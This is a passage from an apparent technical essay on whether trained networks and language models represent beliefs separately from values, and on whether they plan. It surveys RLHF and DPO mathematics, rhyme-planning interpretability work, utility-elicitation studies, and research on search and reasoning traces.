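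Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban and in a DRC network that plays a simplified Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment. Even for the DRC network, Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain what determines when it switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

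The training levels also varied in only some respects. Walls, boxes and targets moved from level to level, and the network learned to take their positions from the observation. When Bush and colleagues made walls appear and disappear in the middle of a level, the network changed its plan. But a push always moved a box by one square, and every step carried the same penalty. Nothing in training rewarded the network for representing either one separately, so these experiments can't show whether a network would learn to separate the effect of a push from the penalty for a step if both had varied.

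## Belief and values in a language model's trained outputs

A language model's training text varies far more than Sokoban levels do. It covers many kinds of situation and people who want different things, so representing facts and goals separately is more useful for predicting it. The simplest case to examine is a model that answers without first writing out its reasoning, with each word coming from a single pass through the network.

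### Pretraining and post-training

In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x, written π₀(y | x), is the product of the probabilities the network assigns to each token in the reply.

These are probabilities of text, which can differ from the probability that the text is true. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to know about the misconception, but not to state it as fact in half of its answers. The probabilities also depend on what writers want. If most people who write about the two doors prefer food to water, a pretrained model will tend to recommend the left door.

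*Post-training* then changes which replies the model favours. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a second network learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise the scores of its replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, usually the pretrained model after further training on good example answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without this penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever text has the highest reward.

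### A formula for the trained model

For each prompt, post-training looks for the new probabilities π that maximize

J(π) = Σ over y of π(y | x) · r(x, y) − b · Σ over y of π(y | x) · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the old one and is 0 if they are identical. The penalty's weight is b.

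To find the best π, define

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/b) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = b · log[ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + b · log Z(x),

and substituting it into J gives

J(π) = b · log Z(x) − b · Σ over y of π(y | x) · log[ π(y | x) / π*(y | x) ].

The first term doesn't depend on π. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is 0 only when they are the same. So π* is the optimum, and each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/b).

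Suppose a prompt asks which door to take, the only possible replies are "left" and "right", and b = 1. One old model gives "left" a probability of 0.8 and "right" 0.2, and the rewards are 0 and 1.39, respectively. Since e^1.39 is about 4, multiplying each probability by e raised to its reward gives about 0.8 for both replies, so the new model gives each a probability of 0.5. A second old model already gives each reply a probability of 0.5, and the rewards are equal, so its probabilities don't change.

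The two finished models behave identically, as the Q-learners A and B did. Their outputs don't show how much of each probability came from the old model and how much from the reward. Rescaling creates a similar ambiguity between probabilities and utilities. How each model got its probabilities matters if the graders stop preferring "right" and engineers repeat the post-training from the old models, because the first model then ends up at 0.8 and 0.2 while the second stays at 0.5 and 0.5.

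Anyone who has the old model can recover the differences in reward between replies to the same prompt. For the first model, log(0.5/0.8) is −0.47 and log(0.5/0.2) is 0.92, a difference of 1.39. For the second, both logarithms are 0, so the two replies have equal rewards. The absolute level of the reward remains unknown because Z(x) is unknown and varies from prompt to prompt, so this method can't compare replies to different prompts. Finding the size of the differences also requires knowing b, since doubling b and all the rewards produces the same model.

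The formula separates what the model was like before post-training from what post-training changed, and each part contains both beliefs and values. The old model's probabilities reflect what writers want as well as what they believe. The recovered reward is a score for a whole reply, so, like a Q-value, it combines facts with preferences. For example, a grader who wants water gives "right" a high score only if he or she thinks there is water on the right. Identifying the old model with beliefs and the reward with values is therefore a mistake, though Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading may encourage it by treating the old model as a prior and e^(r/b) as evidence.

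Engineers could also keep the old model and the reward function separate and combine them only when the model replies. Korbak and colleagues point out that a simple way to do this is to discard unacceptable replies and sample again. In the example, keeping every "right" and a quarter of the "lefts" gives equal numbers of each and takes an average of 2.5 samples per reply. Engineers could then change the reward without retraining the model. Post-training amortizes this procedure into a network that needs only one sample.

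### Direct preference optimization

The unknown Z(x) does not matter when people only compare replies to the same prompt. The usual model of such comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a grader prefers reply y₁ to y₂ as σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A difference in r of 1.39 means graders prefer "right" 80 per cent of the time.

Rafailov and colleagues replaced each reward in this expression with the one recovered from the model's probabilities. The terms in Z(x) cancel, leaving a loss that an engineer can minimize directly:

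−log σ( b · log[ π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x) ] − b · log[ π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x) ] ).

Here y_w is the reply the grader preferred and y_l is the other one. This method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Under ideal conditions it has the same optimum as the procedure that uses both. Rafailov and colleagues write that a single network then represents both the language model and the reward.

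A reward recovered from a model's probabilities is often less reliable than one from a separate scoring component. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same six language models on the same comparisons. The recovered rewards depended more on exact wording. They were less accurate on paraphrased or translated replies, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Raising the probability of one sentence needn't raise the probability of another that means the same thing, even though the difference in wording wouldn't matter to an agent that valued outcomes.

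Razin and colleagues also found that a model's probabilities can rank replies accurately even when the model never produces the good ones. They trained a model to distinguish routes that visit each point in a network once from routes that don't. The recovered reward was right 99.3 per cent of the time on new problems, but the model didn't generate a single valid route. This is possible because, under the formula, a reward advantage of 1.39 raises the probability of a correct reply from one in a billion to only about four in a billion. Comparing the two models reveals the preference, but it has almost no effect on what the model writes.

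### Where real training departs from the formula

The derivation assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities, but a real network's weights link the probabilities of different replies. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what can go wrong using a model with one adjustable number, θ, and three possible replies with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The replies' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first reply's probability lowers the second's. At the start θ is 0, so the replies are equally likely.

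If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third replies, DPO raises θ to match them. With b = 2, θ settles near 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The average reward falls from 2 to 1.88, although the graders made no mistakes. An observer who inferred the rewards from the probabilities would conclude that the best reply was the worst.

Programming choices cause other departures. There are too many possible replies to compute the KL penalty exactly, so programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of including two common estimates in training, and only one gave the correct gradient on average. One incorrect version adds the simplest estimate directly to the loss, where its average gradient is zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect. Another, which many popular training programs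 use, trains stably but doesn't optimize the stated objective.

Some developers drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for training reasoning models, leaves it out on the grounds that such models have to move far from their starting point anyway, and *UloRL* (2025) also leaves it out. With b = 0, the optimal policy in the first door example always answers "right", so the size of the reward difference can't be recovered from the policy, as was the case for the policy-gradient agent. If many replies share the highest reward, the objective doesn't determine how the probability is divided among them. That depends on the old model and the details of training.

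Even with the penalty, a training run may stop short of the optimum. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that when a model's replies differ in variety from people's, the cause could be the optimum itself or a failure to reach it. More data can help only in the second case. A reward recovered from a finished model may likewise reflect the training procedure's errors as well as what the graders wanted.

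### Planning the end of a line

The formula treats a whole reply as a single choice, but a language model writes one token at a time. Choosing a rhyme early makes it easier to write a line that leads up to it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a replacement for parts of the network using *features*, units that often correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how the features affected one another. They then tested the resulting hypotheses on the original model.

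In one couplet, the first line ends with "grab it" and the model ends the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, which introduced a comparison with a starving rabbit. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time.

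This shows that the model uses the planned word. How often it plans is less clear, since Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their method missed the features in some poems, or the model sometimes writes without planning ahead.

Later studies of open models disagree about how common such planning is. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes the model to write both that word (forward planning) and earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Being able to decode the future word does not establish either effect.

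Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). One task was to complete a sentence about someone who handles financial records. To write "an" instead of "a", the model has to anticipate "accountant". The largest model chose "an" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, while the smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many errors in the middle-sized models. On a similar task, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but didn't use that information to choose the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

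Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line, and the largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words it wrote leading up to the new rhyme didn't make that rhyme any more likely than the original words did. They conclude that these models plan forwards in couplets but do little backward planning.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) decoded the upcoming rhyme from activations at the line break in three families of models, more easily in larger models. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, and found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the activations at that position. But *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words before it in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. The difference in methods may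 explain part of the disagreement. Strong steering can make a model write towards a rhyme that it would otherwise have chosen only at the last moment. Replacing the activations at one position can also miss a plan that the network stores in several places.

Even the "rabbit" features could represent either a prediction that the line will end with "rabbit" or an aim to end it that way, so they don't separate belief from values. In pretraining the two are equivalent, because the model is trained to predict words and its predictions become the words it writes. Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations fit this case well. The model would have an aim separate from its prediction only if something made it write towards "rabbit" even when it predicted a different ending.

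Hanna and Ameisen suggest why pretraining may do little to encourage planning. If the model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies the correct "an" before the next prediction, so the mistake has no further consequences. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage more planning.

### Estimating utilities from choices

Planning a rhyme reveals little about what a model would prefer to happen in the world. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They used 500 outcomes, presented each pair in both orders and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then gave each outcome o an average utility μ(o) and a variance σ²(o) to fit

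P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [ μ(x) − μ(y) ] / √( σ²(x) + σ²(y) ) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities 1 apart and variances of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this equation better. Their choices formed a cycle (x over y, y over z and z over x) in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

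However, an agent can choose consistently without representing its values separately from its beliefs. The agent that stores only 4 for left and 5 for right has transitive preferences between the doors, and so does any Q-learner. A number fitted to "you receive a pet parrot" could also combine the results the model expects from having a parrot with how much it favours them.

Mazeika and colleagues' next tests, which bear more directly on this, used small scenarios in which a starting situation leads to a good or bad ending with certain probabilities. For instance, the chance of the good ending might be 70 per cent from one start and 20 per cent from another. If the endings have utilities of 10 and 0, the starts should have utilities of 7 and 2. Larger models came closer to this pattern, and it disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, so the fit wasn't automatic. Similarly, the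 utility of a party winning an election was close to the average utility of its candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

These results suggest that the models' choices reflect what leads to what. But the numbers 7 and 2 are entries in a value function, and a network could store them without storing the 10, the 0 or the probabilities. The election result is an instance of Jeffrey's averaging rule, which many different pairs of probabilities and desirabilities can satisfy. A better test of separability would be to tell the model that one probability had changed, then check whether its utilities for the starts moved by the right amount while those for the endings stayed the same.

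The wording of the questions creates another difficulty. The prompt describes each option as an observation and asks which "implied state of the world" the model prefers, so the model may treat an option as news and guess what else is true. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. This is alarming if it reflects the model's values, but part of the exchange rate could come from guesses about how many people were in danger, which the number saved can suggest. Stating the number in danger in every option would help show how large that part is.

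Forcing a choice can also make a weak tendency look like a value. The order of the options is reversed half the time, so a model that always answers "A" will seem indifferent, but a model with no view on the matter still can't decline to answer. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models chose the option with the highest estimated utility just over 60 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the fitted utilities help predict answers outside the forced-choice format, though they leave a large share of choices unexplained.

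### Looking for facts and evaluations inside the network

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities. The utilities are therefore decodable, but a probe could succeed by combining ordinary facts about an outcome, such as whether anyone dies in it, using weights fitted during the probe's own training. Replacing the model's internal states, as *Where's the Plan?* does to study rhyming, would show whether the model uses a utility to choose.

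Haiku represents some parts of a task, including some factual content, separately enough that researchers can change one part and the model still uses the rest. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activates features for Texas and then answers "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". For prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, they could separately change the relation (from opposite to synonym), the word (from "small" to "hot") and the language of the answer.

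A similar experiment for beliefs and values could use a story about a thirsty woman at the two doors. Swapping the features for the water's location should change which door the model predicts she will take, and so should swapping the features for thirst and hunger. Only the first swap should change the model's answer when asked where the water is. These results would show that the model represents the woman's beliefs and desires separately. They wouldn't show that its own beliefs are separate from the preferences it acquired in post-training, which are in its weights and apply even when no prompt mentions them.

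Retraining can change those preferences. In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in scenarios outside the training data. For such training to change only the model's values, it would have to leave the model's factual predictions unchanged, such as how a policy would affect employment.

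### Are these beliefs and desires?

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes interpreting AI systems' internal states as *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. He argues that listing the concepts a system represents won't be enough to explain it. Finding features for "water" and "right-hand door" in a network doesn't show that the network represents the proposition that there is water behind the right-hand door. Even if it does, the network might believe the proposition, want it to be true or merely be considering it. The difference matters for safety, because a system that believes a disaster has happened will behave very differently from one that wants a disaster to happen.

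Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet the main conditions for having internal representations of the world. They point to a network trained only on lists of Othello moves. A probe could read the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. They also cite evidence that these representations affect what models write. They argue that a model trained only to predict text can still represent the world, because doing so can help it predict text.

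Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. A model that recommends the left door in one conversation and the right door in another, after a trivial change in wording, may not have a goal that explains either answer. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but inconclusive. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whom they cite, take the opposite approach and argue directly from what the models do. Cappelen and Dever hold that a system that can answer questions and make suggestions has beliefs and desires.

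Part of this dispute is about what beliefs and desires are. *Interpretationists* hold that a system has them if attributing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. On this view, a network that fuses the two could still qualify, though its behaviour might fit several attributions equally well. *Representationalists* require internal states that play the right roles, so it matters to them whether separate states carry the fact and the goal. The two door models that end up at 0.5 and 0.5 illustrate the difference. An interpretationist who sees only their answers has no reason to describe them differently. A representationalist would want to know how each network produces those answers. The reward recovered from the formula doesn't show this, because it describes only how training changed the outputs.

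## What kind of computation extended reasoning is

A language model that answers immediately makes one pass through its network for each token. Developers can give it more computation by sampling many answers and keeping the best, by putting the model inside a search program, or by training it to write out extended reasoning before it answers. These methods differ in what proposes options, what predicts their outcomes and what evaluates them. If the evaluator is separate, an engineer can replace it without changing the rest of the system.

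### Sampling many answers and keeping one

In *best-of-N* sampling, a language model writes N complete answers to a question and a separate scorer picks one. The scorer reads finished answers, so nothing has to predict outcomes. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being right, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of 20 is right, but the extra answers help only if the scorer recognizes a right one.

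The scorer is often a *reward model*, a network trained to rate answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that it improves results without changing the language model's weights, so an engineer can swap one scorer for another. But a scorer can't pick an answer that the model never writes. If training has made a model always recommend the right-hand door, a new scorer that prefers the left-hand door won't change the recommendation. Liu and colleagues also find that many reward models become unreliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

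The scorer may itself combine beliefs with values. *Process reward models* rate each step of a solution, and some learn to estimate the chance that a step will lead to a correct answer, which makes them value functions. Unit tests keep beliefs and values separate. The tests specify the outputs the engineer wants, and running the program shows what it actually outputs.

### Searching with a language model

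A search program can also score partial solutions, so that it abandons poor ones early. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes a method called *tree of thoughts* that does this. The program can either keep a fixed number of promising partial solutions at every step, or follow a single path until the score falls below a threshold and then try another.

In 2023, Shibo Hao and colleagues brought this closer to explicit planning with RAP (Reasoning via Planning). They prompted a language model to propose actions and, serving as the world model, to predict the state that would follow each one. Monte Carlo tree search then chose among the predicted futures. In a block-stacking puzzle, the model might propose picking up the blue block and then describe the new arrangement. A step's score could come partly from the model's own rating of the step and partly from a rule, such as how many of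 the goal's conditions the state met. An engineer can replace the rule without affecting the predictions, but replacing the model's rating means writing a new prompt for the same weights that make the predictions.

*Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) describes a related method in which the language model predicts rewards as well as states. The program stores its experience as records of the state, action, reward and next state, and shows some of them to the model as examples. An ordinary Q-learner discards these records. An engineer could change the reward in the relevant records without changing the states or actions.

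Some newer systems try actions out instead of predicting their results. *Policy of Thoughts* (Jiao, Xian and colleagues, 2026) describes one for programming problems. A small language model proposes programs, the computer runs them, and each program's score is the share of unit tests it passes. On one set of competition problems, the model solved 27 per cent with a single attempt, 28 per cent with RAP, 38 per cent with best-of-20 sampling and 50 per cent with the new system.

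Jiao and colleagues' system also uses the scores to train a temporary add-on to the model's weights, and discards the add-on after each problem. It thus amortizes the results of its search while still searching. If an engineer changed the tests halfway through, the add-on would still favour programs that did well on the old tests.

Driving systems still rely on prediction, because trying an action out can be dangerous. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called LCDrive that alternates between proposing actions and predicting their results with a learned world model. Another system, FutureX, uses its world model only when the scene is complex enough to need it.

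A language model can also leave the search to other software. Wang and colleagues describe LLM+P, in which the model translates a problem into a formal planning language and a conventional planner solves it. One file lists the possible actions and their effects, and another gives the starting state and the goal. Anyone can edit the goal without changing the actions, so beliefs and values are as separable as in any explicit planner, provided the translation is correct.

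### One long line of reasoning

A reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning uses one set of weights to propose an approach, work out what follows, evaluate whether the result looks right and determine when to stop, all by choosing the next token. A user can state a different goal in the prompt, but an engineer can't replace the evaluator, because the network has no separate part for evaluation.

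Let x be the question, y the answer and z the *trace*, the text that the model writes in between. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the traces that could lead to it:

P(y | x; θ) = Σ over z of P(z | x; θ) · P(y | x, z; θ).

Suppose a model has to choose between the two original doors. It calculates the expected scores with probability 0.7, and then answers "right" 95 per cent of the time. With probability 0.3, it notes only that food is more likely than water, and then answers "right" 20 per cent of the time. The total probability of "right" is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725. If training raises the probability of calculating to 0.95, the total rises to about 0.91, although the model has become no better at either kind of reasoning.

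A policy gradient treats the trace as part of the action. It multiplies the reward by

∇ log P(z | x; θ) + ∇ log P(y | x, z; θ),

so a good answer strengthens the thoughts that came before it, whether or not each one helped. The result is still an amortized policy, but it now covers thoughts as well as answers, and acting takes many more runs of the network.

There are far too many traces to add up, and a single run samples just one. *Self-consistency*, another method in the review by Wang and colleagues, estimates the sum by sampling several traces and taking the most common answer. If each run has a 0.725 chance of answering "right", the majority answer from 25 runs will be "right" about 99 per cent of the time. Self-consistency evaluates answers by vote, so it has no scorer to replace.

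The same weights can also answer without a reasoning trace. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains how the Qwen3 models do this. Software inserts an empty reasoning block, and the model, which has trained on examples with and without traces, answers directly. In the formula, this sets z to the empty text.

Writing the model as a sum over traces doesn't rule out planning. One reader of Millidge's essay on direct and amortized optimization objected that any system can be described as modelling a probability distribution. Even a planner that breaks ties at random has some probability of taking each action. The formula describes what training adjusts, but researchers have to examine traces to find out whether they carry out a search.

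### Does the trace do the planning?

Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning were that an agent forms plans, evaluates them and is influenced by them when it acts. Here is an invented trace about the doors and the pond:

> Left has food 80 per cent of the time, which is worth 4. If there's no food, I can take the back exit to the pond, which adds 1.8, so left is worth 5.8 and right is worth 5. Wait, the note says the exit is bricked up. Then left is only worth 4, so I'll go right.

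The text contains a sequence of actions (go left, then take the exit), an evaluation based on what would happen, and a rejection of the plan when a fact rules it out. But the text can't show that any of these steps influenced the choice, since a model that tends to recommend the right-hand door could have written the same words. To test for influence, a researcher could change the sentence about the exit and see whether the answer changes.

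Chen, Li and colleagues ran tests of this kind on the board game four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026). They collected 9,696 traces from 14 models and used another model to turn each trace into a tree of the moves considered in it. The models' deepest lines averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves, while earlier research put human players at 4 to 6. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once they took this into account, looking further ahead made no detectable difference.

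They then compared two rules for predicting a model's move from its tree. The full-search rule scored the positions at the ends of the lines and passed the scores back to the first moves, assuming best play by each side. The short-sighted rule scored only the position immediately after each first move, and it predicted better for every model. When the rules disagreed and one was right, the short-sighted rule was right in 1,236 cases and the full-search rule in 512.

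Chen and colleagues deleted parts of three models' reasoning traces and had the models choose a move again. Removing the discussion of the chosen move changed the choice in 32 to 60 per cent of cases, while removing the longest discussion of a rejected move changed it in about 1 per cent or fewer. The models were therefore using their traces. But restoring only the paragraphs about the chosen move's immediate effects reduced the rate of changes to below 5 per cent, and restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

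A paragraph about immediate effects might contain a conclusion that the model reached by looking further ahead, and the deletions wouldn't remove it. The success of the short-sighted rule makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. So in this game, the traces meet the third condition for the first move but hardly at all for the moves after it. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring deep lines could be sensible if the models' predictions become unreliable at that depth.

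In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) found disorganized search in a harder game. They gave models 600 Go problems in which one side must save or capture a group of stones. They measured how much of each trace dealt with wrong first moves, how early the right one appeared and whether the model tried it first. Most models searched more like an unguided program than like KataGo, a Go engine whose neural network directs its search. Stronger models found the right move sooner and stayed with it, but longer traces didn't necessarily contain better searches. For models whose companies release only summaries of their reasoning, the measurements describe the summaries.

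A model can search without writing out the steps in words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a network that runs the same layers repeatedly before it answers a multiple-choice question. The network first spread probability over several answers and then settled on one, which it later abandoned in 32 per cent of cases. These reversals improved accuracy. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which suggests that the network was correcting a plausible first guess.

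### The case that reasoning models are becoming planners

Millidge thought a single pass through a language model left little room for powerful search, because the pass has a fixed length and can't branch. He said chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps, brings out a very basic ability to plan. He also thought search could develop across many passes, with later passes using information from earlier ones.

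Readers disagreed about whether models search within a single pass. One replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that models that imitate goal-directed people so well may already do something like search inside a pass. Another answered that heuristics learned from enough data could produce the same behaviour without search. Readers disagreed less about writing steps out. One pointed out that each token a model writes becomes an input to the next pass, which gives the system the loop that the network lacks.

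The loop lets many more steps depend on one another. A network with 60 layers can perform at most 60 operations in sequence before it produces a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, the longest possible sequence is about 60,000 operations. A planner needs long sequences because it can't evaluate a position before it has worked out how to reach it.

A trace also lets a model learn from its failures on a problem. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) treats the untrained model as a prior over traces. Reflection updates this prior by showing where an attempt went wrong. Suppose a model starts with the right method 10 per cent of the time and the same wrong method otherwise. If its attempts are independent, it needs 10 on average to reach the right method. If it recognizes the failure and rules out the wrong method, it needs at most two.

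Longer thinking also improves results when the weights stay the same. Chen and colleagues ran one model, GPT-OSS-120B, at two levels of reasoning effort, and it considered more moves and won more games at the higher level. An explicit planner also improves with more time, but so might a learned routine that needs many steps to finish, as with the Sokoban network.

Performance on new planning problems is better evidence. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new problems, some with hundreds of blocks to stack and solutions of more than 1,000 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools. The best of three conventional planners solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205, an improvement that Corrêa and colleagues attribute to training for reasoning. In *End-to-end PDDL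 Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 per cent on four sets of problems from an older benchmark, with or without a conventional planner.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every meaningful name with a random string. This makes no difference to a conventional planner, which uses only the formal rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, though it wrote much longer traces. In four of the eight types of problem, it often identified the original puzzle in its traces, so memory may have helped. In the other four it never did, and it solved only seven fewer problems in total than before. A system that relied mostly on familiar names would have done much worse.

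### The case that they run learned routines

Other models depended more on the names. GPT-5 fell from 205 solved problems to 152, and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93. The traces also show Gemini using known methods. To stack blocks, it often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up, which works for any number of blocks with almost no search. On Sokoban, where a plausible push can make a level unsolvable, Gemini solved 15 of 45 problems, compared with 22 for the best conventional planner.

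Reasoning models can also start a careful search for irrelevant reasons. According to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), models backtracked more and wrote longer answers when they began a trace with "Okay" or "Alright" than when they began with "Let" or "To". Their choice of approach depended more on incidental wording in the question than on the structure of the problem. By default, they reasoned too much about simple factual questions, where backtracking made them less accurate, and too little about arithmetic with altered rules, where it helped. A good planner would search longer where that was likely to improve its choice.

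The network's internals give a similar impression. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) compared a small reasoning model's activations when it wrote a trace and when it answered directly. With a trace, a few features were strongly active regardless of the problem's difficulty. Suppressing the most active ones made the model write more, with more remarks about its own thinking but less useful content. The paper describes reasoning as a mode of control that affects the whole network, not a separate module.

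A network can, however, learn the search procedure itself. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists several methods that teach it. Stream of Search writes out a search program's steps, including its dead ends, and trains a model to continue them. ASTRO does the same with text based on Monte Carlo tree search. These models also learn how to carry out a search, whereas the network that learned from AlphaZero's chosen moves received only the results. A model that reliably used this procedure on new problems would be planning, even though it had learned the procedure by imitation. The four-in-a-row results show that a model can imitate the steps of a search without using the results to make its choice.

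### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or select them?

If the base model can already reason, reinforcement learning may mostly teach it when to do so. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using 120 problems from a mathematics competition. The base model solved 10.0 per cent of them per attempt, and a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19.3 per cent. They then had the base model write the text, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4 per cent of tokens and raised the score to 18.4 per cent, recovering about nine-tenths of the gain.

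Making the base model start with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2 per cent, but fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" could not reproduce the rest of the gain. The trained model had learned which token to choose in a particular context, for example where to start checking whether two sets of solutions overlap. The base model could do most of the reasoning that followed such a choice.

Selecting among existing approaches can also make a model lose some of them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that training with a vanishingly small KL penalty leaves only the strategies with the most support from the training problems and keeps the base model's relative preferences among them. Suppose a base model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training favours B and C equally over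 A. The probabilities of B and C become 0.75 and 0.25. A disappears, so the model fails on any new problem that only A can solve.

Experiments gave more mixed results. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers from a base model with 16 from its trained version for each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct approaches fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16. A larger sample from the base model might have included some of these approaches. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model usually solved more mathematics problems than the trained one. But on a task that the base model rarely solved, training raised the share of problems solved at least once from 34 to 51 per cent.

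Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found clearer evidence of new abilities by controlling everything a small model had seen. They trained it to replace groups of letters one step at a time, for example "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. Some of the problems were too long to solve one step at a time within its text limit. The model learned to combine steps, replacing "bae" with "a" directly, and reused these shortcuts on later problems. It could then reliably solve the two hardest groups of problems within 16 attempts, though before the reward training it had solved none of them in 1,024.

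A model's earlier training affects how well it learns to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model combine skills in longer chains only if earlier training had included short combinations. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a model that had seen only three-step combinations learned to separate the skills and use them in new combinations.

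The contrast between adding and selecting is partly a matter of degree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a base model gets each of 50 steps right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the chain about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises this to 95 per cent, it succeeds about once in 13. The base model could already do each step, but it was unlikely to complete the whole chain in 1,024 attempts.

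So reasoning in the base model doesn't rule out planning in the trained model. AlphaZero's search also consists of simple steps that a program could perform before anyone combined them. Evidence on whether the model uses its steps to compare outcomes matters more here than evidence on where the steps came from. The four-in-a-row study supports such comparison only for immediate outcomes.

### Training reasoning back into direct answers

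Written reasoning costs time and money on every question, so developers also train faster models on its results. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes how people do something similar when they turn the conclusions of slow reasoning into quick pattern recognition.

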